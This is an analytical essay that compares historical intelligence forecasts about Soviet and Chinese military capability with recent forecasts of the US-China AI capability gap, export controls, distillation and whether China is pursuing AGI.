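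On growth, then, the CIA corrected an alarmist forecast. The dispute was mostly about size. When the agency's economists valued both countries' output for 1955 at American prices, the Soviet economy was 53.4 percent as large as the American one. At Soviet prices it was 26.8 percent as large. Each country looks bigger at the other's prices, because it tends to produce a lot of what is cheap at home and expensive abroad. The economists usually published the geometric mean of the two results:

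√(53.4 × 26.8) ≈ 37.8 percent

An analyst could honestly quote any of these three figures, even though the highest is twice the lowest. Forecasts of when China's economy will overtake America's depend on a similar choice of measure.

In a 1984 paper the CIA put the Soviet economy at 55 percent of America's. Critics objected that Soviet goods were so poor that the true figure must be much lower, and the agency described its ratios as an upper bound. Noren thinks realistic corrections would not lower a figure of 50 percent to less than 40. James Millar, who chaired an outside review for the House intelligence committee, reported that most of the CIA's work on Soviet growth through 1988 was accurate. The reviewers also found the dollar comparisons misleading and the estimates of the defense burden poorly supported. At the 2001 conference, Charles Wolf, an economist at RAND, gave the agency a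 strong B for scholarship but a strong C for accuracy.

Estimates of Soviet military spending were worse. In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of defense's share of the Soviet economy from less than 8 percent to between 11 and 13 percent. About 90 percent of the increase in estimated spending came from better information on prices, not from weapons that analysts had missed. The CIA's picture of Soviet forces had changed little, but it now believed that Moscow was paying far more for them. Americans could take the higher cost as a sign of great determination, which was alarming, or inefficiency, which was reassuring.

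The agency then kept reporting growth of 4 to 5 percent a year in Soviet military spending until a 1982 review showed that the rate since 1976 had been about 2 percent. Weapons purchases had hardly grown. Senior people at the CIA and the Pentagon resisted the correction because President Reagan was increasing American military spending to counter the Soviet threat. After the agency told Congress about the correction in 1983, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and other officials stopped mentioning the comparison. Politics affected how officials used the estimate more than how analysts prepared it, since the analysts did publish the lower figure.

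The CIA had a fairly accurate picture of Soviet economic decline but did not make a good political forecast from it. In July 1984, eight months before Gorbachev took power, it thought there was little chance that the slowdown would bring widespread unrest, major liberalization or leaders with very different foreign aims by 1990.

### China's warheads

In 2020 the Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 nuclear warheads and would at least double that number within ten years. By the end of 2024 it put the stockpile in the low 600s. Steady growth at the projected rate would have produced fewer than 300 by then. The forecast was not strictly wrong, because it said "at least", but it would have badly misled anyone planning for 400 warheads in 2030.

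The Pentagon quickly raised its forecast, projecting in 2021 that China would have 1,000 warheads by 2030. It has kept that figure since, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Says Chinese Nuclear Arsenal Still Growing*. In the summer of 2021, independent researchers using commercial satellite pictures had found two large fields of new missile silos in western China. The old projection had assumed that China's long history of restraint would continue, as American estimates of Soviet ICBMs in the 1960s had assumed of the Soviet Union.

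Part of the error may come from the starting figure. Independent analysts put China's stockpile above 300 warheads in 2020, so some of the apparent growth since then may reflect an initial undercount. No outsider has counted the warheads, so analysts infer their number from launchers and from China's capacity to make nuclear material. A photograph of a silo doesn't show whether it holds a missile.

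Forecasters disagree about how fast China's nuclear arsenal will grow over the next few years. The Pentagon's December 2025 report said that China had produced warheads more slowly in 2024 but was still on track for more than 1,000 by 2030. That would require adding about 65 a year, compared with about 100 a year between 2020 and 2024. The Federation of American Scientists, which keeps its own count of nuclear forces, finds the projection increasingly plausible. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider 2026), written for a hawkish institute, questions how a slowdown fits with what the Pentagon also calls a massive expansion. Past estimates have been wrong in both directions, too high in the missile gap and too low in 2020, so neither case alone is a good guide to whether Schneider's worry is justified.

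### What outsiders can measure about AI

Analysts were sometimes too alarmed and sometimes too complacent, occasionally in the same agency in the same year. Their largest errors about existing weapons came before the U-2 and the satellites, when they could observe the least. Most corrections came from new measurements, drawn from photographs, missile tests or radioactive dust. The Air Force and the Army argued about ICBMs for years without settling anything, and by Garthoff's account Team B had little effect on later estimates.

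The 1960 revision of the US estimate of Soviet troop numbers is a partial exception. Khrushchev announced that the Soviet armed forces had 3.6 million men, well below the American estimate of 4.3 million. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, ordered a review of the evidence. When the military services had to justify their numbers in detail, they often couldn't, and the agencies concluded that Khrushchev was substantially right. The review worked because the agencies had a specific figure from the rival to test.

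Estimates of Chinese AI are reliable for published models, because anyone can download and test many of the leading ones. That is better access than satellites gave to Soviet missiles. So the best evidence on race claim 1, the forecast that China will match or pass the United States in AI, is available to analysts in both countries. But tests cover only what companies choose to release, and an accurate measurement of today's capability gap is no better a guide to the gap in 2030 than an accurate count of Soviet missiles in 1964 was to the count in 1970.

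Nobody outside China has a comparable view of its computing power. Analysts can add up known imports of advanced chips and estimate how many Chinese factories make, but smuggled chips, unreported production and chips rented abroad leave large gaps. Satellites can photograph a data center and its power supply, but not the processors inside. Calculating China's limits from known chip supplies repeats the CIA's reasoning from known uranium deposits. The opposite error is to assume that hidden data centers fill the gaps, as the Air Force assumed that unphotographed territory contained missiles.

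Secret projects are the hardest case, and they matter most for race claim 2, the forecast that Beijing is racing to build AGI. A large secret project would still need electricity, specialized memory chips and several hundred skilled people, so unusual purchases or researchers disappearing from public life could reveal it. In 1947, analysts had evidence of the calcium shipments, which could have revealed the Soviet bomb program, but they explained it away. Analysts who believe China has or doesn't have such a project could guard against the same mistake by writing down beforehand which purchases or disappearances would change their estimate, and by how much.

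## How have predictions about China's AI capability turned out?

Forecasts comparing Chinese and American AI models have both badly overestimated and badly underestimated China, even though published models are easy to test. In 2021 the Air Force's first chief software officer resigned and said that China had effectively won the AI race. In 2024 Eric Schmidt, who had led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), thought the United States was two or three years ahead. Eight months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model only a few months behind OpenAI's best.

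Epoch AI, a research group, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which provides a common measure for checking these forecasts. On this index, every leading model since 2023 has been American. Through the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a gap ranging from four to 14 months.

### Forecasts made between 2018 and 2023

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Beijing who had run Google's China business, made the most detailed early forecast in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. He thought researchers had already made the big breakthrough, and that China's huge supply of data, hard-driving entrepreneurs and helpful government would give it an advantage in turning that breakthrough into products. He estimated how China and the United States compared in four areas of AI at the time, and how they would compare five years later.

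| Area | US–China balance, 2018 | Lee's forecast for 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet services, such as recommending videos | 50–50 | 40–60 |
| Business uses, such as judging loans | 90–10 | 70–30 |
| Perception, such as recognizing faces | 40–60 | 20–80 |
| Autonomous machines, such as self-driving cars | 90–10 | 50–50 |

These ratios are rough shares of capability rather than probabilities, so Brier scores don't apply to them. At least two look sound. By 2023, American companies were imitating the video feed of TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance owns, and both Waymo in the United States and Baidu in China had driverless taxis on the road.

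But Lee's list left out language models. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used the transformer, a design Google researchers had published in 2017, a year before Lee's book came out. Chinese companies spent 2023 trying to catch up, so a reader who relied on Lee would have been wrong about the part of AI that mattered most that year.

The NSCAI's "reasonable chance" forecast of 2021 runs until about 2031. Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force software chief, was far more definite, telling the *Financial Times* in October 2021 that the United States would have no chance against China in 15 to 20 years and that the contest was already over. His long-range forecast can't be scored before 2036, but American companies have led ever since he said the contest was over.

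After ChatGPT's release, specialists instead underestimated China. In June 2023, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding, researchers who followed Chinese AI, responded in *Foreign Affairs* to people who opposed regulating American AI for fear of China. In "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess," they argued that Chinese developers relied heavily on American research and that chip controls, a weak economy and Beijing's censors would all hold them back. They judged the best Chinese language models to be at least two or three years behind.

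If Chinese companies had stayed at least two years behind, none would have matched GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, before the spring of 2025. DeepSeek's R1 scored 139 on the index in January 2025, far above GPT-4's 126. Toner, Xiao and Ding were right that American companies led and that Chinese ones learned from them, but they were wrong to treat this dependence as a reason for a long gap, because published research also lets a follower catch up quickly.

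### How many months behind?

Analysts convert the gap in test scores into time by finding when American models reached a Chinese model's current score. Usually no American model has exactly that score, because companies release models weeks or months apart. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, describes three ways to handle this. An analyst can count from the American model with the closest higher score, count from the one with the closest lower score, or draw smooth lines through both countries' scores and measure how far apart they are in time.

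R1's estimated lag depends heavily on how it is measured. R1 came out on January 20, 2025, with a score of 139.3. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1-mini (September 12, 2024) a score of 136.6 and its successor o1 (December 17, 2024) a score of 142.7. China was just over four months behind if the lag is counted from o1-mini, which R1 beat, and one month behind if it is counted from o1, which R1 did not beat. A straight line between the two American models reaches 139.3 in late October, which makes the lag about three months.

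The lag also depends on the day an analyst measures it, because it grows until the next strong Chinese release. On the straight-line method, it was about three months when R1 appeared, nearly eight on July 24, 2025, and under four the next day, when Alibaba released a new version of its Qwen model. By the end of December it had grown to about nine. An analyst could therefore have used accurate figures from 2025 to report either a closing gap or a widening one. The scores are also uncertain by two or three points either way, and American models were gaining 14 points a year, so each of these lags could be off by about two months.

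The choice of tests matters even more. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the US Commerce Department, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the leading American models, level with OpenAI's GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own test results implied a lag of about two months.

CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

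*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

and a statistical program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. A task that nearly every model solves does little to separate them. The table compares V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the evaluation.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three math competitions, averaged | 98% | 96% | 2 |
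| FrontierScience, expert-level science problems | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking challenges | 71% | 32% | 39 |

DeepSeek left the last three tests out of its report. Both organizations have an interest in the answer, since DeepSeek wants customers and CAISI's duties include advancing American leadership in AI. But CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and two of the tests use private tasks, which makes it much harder for a developer to train on the answers. CAISI's figure is probably the better guide to how V4 Pro would handle unfamiliar work. CAISI also weighted five fields equally, so one set of hacking problems counted as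 much as three math competitions, where there was almost no gap.

Other measurements from 2026 mostly fall between the two figures. They compare closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Analysts often use the strongest open-weight models as a stand-in for China because most of them are Chinese. According to *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier (Clark, 2026). The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI put the average lag on the general index since January 2026 at four months. In October, *The Epoch Brief* put the lag at six to seven months for hacking alone (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

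### The 3 percent gap

Also in October, Bloomberg's research arm, Bloomberg Intelligence, reported that China's best models were only about 3 percent behind, the narrowest gap on record. The gap had been 15 percent earlier in the year and 9 percent in May, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

The figure comes from two scores on LiveBench, a public ranking. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, according to 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), a Chinese account of the report. The 2.3-point difference is 2.8 percent of the higher score. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Robert Lea, the analyst who wrote the report, called DeepSeek's performance comparable to that of the leading American systems but warned that such rankings change.

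DeepSeek's model missed 18.9 points on the test and Anthropic's missed 16.6, so DeepSeek's missed 14 percent more. Neither that figure nor a percentage difference in scores measures ability or how long DeepSeek would need to earn the points it missed.

Different rankings also give different percentages for the gap. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7 percent, while Bloomberg Intelligence's measure was still at 9 percent in May. The fall from nine to two percent that Abiri cites came from Arena, a site where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. Arena's ratings have no natural zero, so the percentage gap between two models depends on where the scale starts. A model rated 1,500 leads one rated 1,460 by 2.7 percent, and users prefer its answer about 56 percent of the time. If the site added 1,000 points to every rating, the lead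 would shrink to 1.6 percent with no change in the votes.

The 3 percent figure is good evidence that the best Chinese model does nearly as well as the best American one on a popular public test, but weak evidence that the American lead is about to disappear. On harder or less familiar tasks, the 2026 measurements suggest that Chinese models lag by four to eight months.

### DeepSeek in January 2025

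Prominent estimates of the gap were in years before R1 and in months after it. The last column of the table shows how long American models had been ahead of the best Chinese score at the time, by the straight-line method. By this measure, the 2024 gap was the longest on record.

| Date | Who | China's lag, in their view | Lag on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Joe Tsai, chairman of Alibaba | Two years | 14 months at most |
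| May 2024 | Eric Schmidt | Two or three years | 14 months at most |
| March 2025 | Kai-Fu Lee | Three months in some core technologies | About five months |
| June 2025 | David Sacks, White House adviser on AI | Three to six months | About six months |

Schmidt had started to change his mind before R1. In November 2024 he said the quality of recent Chinese models had shocked him, because he had expected the chip controls to hold China back. Gul (2026) points out in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that most people outside the field had not yet heard of DeepSeek. Gul thinks China is hard to watch because strong models can come from almost anywhere, and DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund.

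The first reaction to R1 went too far. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company, and American technology stocks together lost about $1 trillion. Investors had read that DeepSeek trained the model underneath R1 for about $6 million, and many concluded that American companies were wasting money on chips. But the $6 million covered only the final training run, and left out research, salaries and the cost of the chips. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment." After Sputnik's launch in 1957, Americans also drew conclusions about the number of Soviet missiles from a single rocket.

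Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued within days that DeepSeek's underlying model was close to American models seven to ten months older, and that its cost was roughly in line with the existing downward trend. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and Amodei supports chip controls, but later evidence mostly supported him. By July Nvidia had become the first company worth $4 trillion, and American companies then increased their spending on data centers. That autumn CAISI found the best American model ahead of DeepSeek's V3.1 on almost every test, by the widest margin in software and hacking. In November CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, the strongest Chinese model yet, but behind the leading American ones.

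Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, told China Daily in October 2026 that the gap had been two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months since. Two to three years is more than any gap on the index since 2023, and two to three months was accurate only briefly in 2025. The correction after R1 was therefore only partial. Investors reversed their judgment on chips, while estimates of the gap in years have rightly mostly disappeared.

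### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot caused a second surprise eighteen months later, when it released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. According to Gordon (2026), in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, many observers, including Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to approach the best American ones for another six months. Elon Musk had suggested this would happen in the first quarter of 2027.

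Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 trailed only the two newest American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in Artificial Analysis's tests, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. It ranked first on Arena for front-end coding, which means building the visible part of websites. It cost $15 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, compared with $50 for Fable 5.

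*China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) said that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone," but also mentioned that newer American models were on the way. Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI." Shares in TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, fell 7 percent the next day. Nvidia fell only about 1 percent, perhaps because investors had learned from 2025.

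Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautions that early test results might overstate K3's reliability in real work. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that Moonshot itself admitted "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with the two American leaders, and that some critics suspected Chinese companies of training their models to do well on the tests.

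A week after the release, the British and American testing institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable models finished it in six or seven. In the other test, models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 never did. On both tests, K3 did beat GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model for hacking.

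The institutes call these results preliminary, and their overall hacking score for K3 is based only on the 41 browser flaws. Still, K3 fell too far short to have caught up in every respect. The forecast that China needed six more months was wrong for most public tests but may have been right for hacking, so how accurate Amodei was depends on what he meant by approaching the best American models.

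State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* has a similar problem. It predicts that a Chinese lab will overtake the American-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard and hold first place long enough to change market perception. Forecasters could disagree about whether K3's lead in Arena's front-end coding ranking counts, because the prediction has no rule about specialized rankings and no minimum number of weeks.

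American companies soon released stronger models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index in November, about 20 points above the best score of late 2025. Progress was faster than the earlier trend predicted. Later that month, eight weeks after the reports of a record 3 percent gap, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. The warning and the reports can both be reasonable, because one gives the gap in months and the other in percent, and the lag grows between Chinese releases.

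### Have chip controls decided the race?

Some forecasts about the race hold that a particular policy, such as chip export controls, will decide the result. When the United States imposed the controls in October 2022, supporters expected them to keep China's chipmakers and AI developers well behind, while critics expected them to fail or backfire. Peter Wennink, then head of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, predicted in January 2023 that China would eventually develop whatever it could not buy.

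Supporters of US export controls made poor forecasts about Chinese chipmaking. The controls were meant to stop Chinese factories from making advanced chips of about 14 nanometers or smaller. In August 2023 Huawei started selling a phone with a 7-nanometer chip from SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said she saw no evidence SMIC could make such chips in large numbers. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Industry estimates of its 2025 shipments reach about 800,000.

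Both cases are less damaging than they look. SMIC had made a simple 7-nanometer chip by the summer of 2022, before the controls existed, so that chip can't show that the controls failed. Many of Huawei's AI chips contained parts that TSMC had made for another customer, which passed them on to Huawei. Those chips are evidence of a leak, but they are little evidence of what SMIC's factories can do. The NSCAI had also set a goal of staying two generations ahead in chipmaking. When Huawei's phone appeared, TSMC was making 3-nanometer chips, two generations beyond 7, so the lead was about as long as the commission wanted, though a Taiwanese company held it.

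The controls had a clearer effect on computing power, though nobody knows its size. Since 2022, by Bogaart and colleagues' count, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. New capacity worldwide doubles every nine months. If both countries' capacity grows at that pace, China's sevenfold disadvantage amounts to 2.8 doublings, or about two years:

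log₂(72 ÷ 10) × 9 months ≈ 26 months

Chinese models are only months behind despite the sevenfold difference, so other factors must make up for most of it. These may include more efficient training, published research, chips rented abroad, learning from American models, and smuggling. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. The calculation can't show how much of the sevenfold difference the controls caused, because American companies would probably have outspent Chinese ones without them.

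Chinese developers say that the shortage hurts. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Grace Shao, an analyst whom Gordon quotes, says that laboratories are so short of computing power that many use it cautiously. The shortage may also have led them to use computing power more efficiently, which would help explain their low prices.

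The controls have also pushed Chinese companies toward local chips. In June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, a very large model trained entirely on Chinese chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told Gordon that this would have been inconceivable in October 2022. Wennink's forecast therefore looks right so far for AI chips, but he gave no date, and China still doesn't make machines like ASML's best in commercial quantities.

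R1 and K3 are poor tests of US chip export controls, and of 2022 forecasts about their effects, because the controls have changed repeatedly since then. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rules and that the United States did not ban until 2023. The United States tightened the rules again in 2024, banned a weaker Nvidia chip in April 2025, allowed it again that summer, and in December 2025 agreed to sales of the much stronger H200.

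The strong form of claim 6 has done badly. Four years of export controls have not settled the contest, and Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) reports analysts' view that K3 shows the limits of the controls. The forecast that controls would make no difference also lacks support. They have probably added some months to the US-China gap, but nobody has a sound estimate of how many.

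### How much does China owe to American models?

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model large numbers of questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. The strong model's owner has already paid for the expensive work of finding out what a good answer looks like, so the copier needs fewer chips. Widespread distillation could therefore make the chip controls less effective.

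Chinese developers do use American models to train their own. Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and official documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), and found increasingly sophisticated methods. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of using millions of exchanges with American models as training data. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's work.

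Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither side supported its view with a measurement, and each has an interest in the view it holds.

The Decoder reads K3's weakness at hacking as support for the allegations. American companies block most dangerous hacking requests in the versions that customers can use, so a model that learned from those versions would pick up little of the skill. The testing institutes tested the American models with these safeguards switched off, which makes the explanation plausible. But K3 would have the same weakness if Moonshot had put less effort into training it to hack.

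American developers now also build products on Chinese open-weight models, as Hsiao (2026) describes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, acknowledged in March 2026 that its Composer 2 agent ran on an earlier Kimi model. The usefulness of Chinese models doesn't refute the accusations of distillation, because distilled models can be useful too.

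Race claim 1, the forecast that China will match or pass the United States, depends heavily on how much of China's AI capability is homegrown. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate homegrown capability from capability derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They ask what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. A lag of eight months is consistent with either source being the larger one. If most of China's capability is derived, Chinese companies could stay a few months behind for years without taking the lead, and they would slow down when the Americans did. If most of it is homegrown, they could catch up and pass the Americans.

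A crackdown on distillation might show which explanation is correct. If American companies block distillation and the official quoted by Reuters is right, the gap should widen within about a year. But Ahmed lists export controls and the distillation crackdown together as pressures on Chinese laboratories, so both sides could still claim to be right even if the gap reached nine months.

### Forecasts of AI progress in general

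Some of the surprise at R1 and K3 may have come from low expectations of AI progress in general rather than of China. Someone who expects AI to improve slowly will be astonished by a strong Chinese model even if it trails by the usual seven months. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts gave probabilities on 172 questions, offers evidence that people did expect slow progress. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions.

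| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a test of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. A forecaster who gave the Olympiad result a 2.3 percent chance would have a Brier score of 0.95 on that question, where 1 is the worst possible. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable power was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. So their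 underestimate of AI did not come from a general doubt about technology.

Individual forecasters in the tournament could not beat a no-change forecast or a simple extension of the current trend, partly because many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change forecast, but it did not beat the trend extension. The institute found no link between accuracy on these short-range questions and views about catastrophe by 2100, so a good record of forecasting test scores is not a reason to trust someone's view of a distant race.

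The four AI questions were about how good the best system would be, whichever country built it, so a forecaster could underestimate AI progress and still be right about which country leads. The tournament's next large set of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and experts gave it 9 percent.

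### Forecasts for 2030

In the most prominent current forecast about China's AI, published on October 28, 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence predicted that China would lead in eight of 17 key industries, including large language models, by the end of 2030. 凤凰网 reported the forecast in Chinese under the headline *彭博行业研究：中国AI大模型将在2030年引领全球* (2026), or "Bloomberg Intelligence: China's large AI models will lead the world in 2030."

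The forecast is more cautious than its headline. The analysts, led by Francis Chan, expect the United States and China to lead AI jointly, with neither dominant. They think American models may keep a slight edge at the frontier, while China's skill at making software efficient gives it an advantage in low-cost applications. They expect China to narrow the gap in chips without becoming fully self-sufficient. If an American model is the world's best in December 2030 and Chinese models are the most widely used, readers could call the forecast wrong based on its headline or right based on its details.

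Extending recent trends gives contradictory answers. Bloomberg Intelligence's figures for the US lead fell from 15 percent to 9 to 3 within 2026, and a straight line through them would have China overtaking the United States around the start of 2027. China's lag in months, however, grew from three to nine within 2025. Banks also made the mistake of extending recent trends when predicting the date China's economy would pass America's, moving it closer after every good year. No one can score the 2030 forecast until Bloomberg Intelligence names the ranking it means by "lead," and it would help to do so well before the results are in.

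## Is China racing to build AGI, and who says it is?

Race claim 2, the forecast that Beijing is racing to build AGI, is about what China's leaders want. The capability gap can't settle it, because a country can build excellent AI models without trying to be first to AGI. On the public evidence up to December 2026, China's leaders are not racing to build AGI. But several of the country's leading AI companies are trying to build it, and a state fund has invested in at least one of them.

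Beijing has shown no outward signs of racing to build AGI, such as a single national project, budgets that name AGI as the target, or looser rules for its best AI labs.

### What Beijing's plans are for

China's main AI policy is the AI+ Initiative, which its cabinet, the State Council, issued in August 2025. Its headline targets are for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach an adoption rate of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The initiative doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets China's economic priorities for 2026 to 2030, mentions AGI, but only in a pledge to "explore development paths" for it.

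Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, quotes Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment. Sheehan thinks Americans ask whether every new result means AGI is close, while China's leaders look at the same result without that end point in mind and see AI as a way to help a huge number of industries. China's top economic planning agency similarly likened AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet in the party newspaper, the *People's Daily*. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes officials intent on widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer, though he still calls this a war for AI supremacy.

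The Chinese government has not moved to pool the country's computing power. It would have a strong reason to do so if it wanted to build AGI first, because only about a tenth of the world's new AI capacity has gone to China since 2022. It also still requires companies to get regulators' clearance before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, as it has since 2023.

Spending supports the same conclusion. According to Transformer, the Beijing developer Zhipu AI raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock-market listing, while OpenAI received $13 billion from Microsoft alone. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan says Chinese developers are "racing along other axes of progress," by which he means efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines.

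Low spending is the weakest part of this case, because it could reflect a shortage of chips and money as easily as a lack of interest. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese laboratories have so little computing power that betting everything on it wouldn't make sense. That explains their behavior well, but it implies that they could change course if they got more chips.

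The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, is ambiguous and translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence." In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo told officials to take its development seriously. The Politburo may have meant AI that matches people at most work, or chatbots like ChatGPT, which had come out five months earlier.

### What DeepSeek told its investors

The best evidence for the opposing view is a transcript, leaked in July, of a May 2026 meeting at which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke to potential investors for nearly four hours. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*), but a firm that had invested in DeepSeek told a Chinese newspaper that it was genuine (李 and 温, 2026, *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*).

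Liang said that DeepSeek works only on the main line to AGI and treats consumer and business products as by-products. He described progress as a staircase. Last year's step was teaching models to reason at length before answering, and this year's is agents that carry out tasks. He expects continual learning next, which would let a model keep learning after its training ends. After that he expects a model that can research and build its own successor, and then robots that can do housework or look after the elderly.

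This staircase weakens a common argument that Chinese scientists mean something different by AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, both hold that real AGI needs a body and contact with the physical world. Thompson quotes the researcher Zilan Qian, who finds that Chinese thinking generally leans that way. But Liang puts robots last, after self-improving AI, which is close to the order many people in Silicon Valley expect.

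He also said that only a lack of chips kept DeepSeek's models from being larger. Training a model as large as the world's biggest would, he said, take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s, not counting any needed for research. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a collection of quotations from the transcript, gives DeepSeek's stock as the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. Liang said the company was 12 to 18 months behind the Americans and had a twentieth of their computing power. He wants efficiency partly because cheaper computation lets him train larger models, so for DeepSeek at least, the race for efficiency, one of Chan's other axes, is also a way of pursuing AGI.

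Other companies have similar aims. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). Moonshot also names AGI as a goal. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Chinese developers were trying to catch up in recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better versions of itself. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea." jacquesthibs thinks Chinese companies are becoming convinced that AGI is coming, but not yet that superintelligence is.

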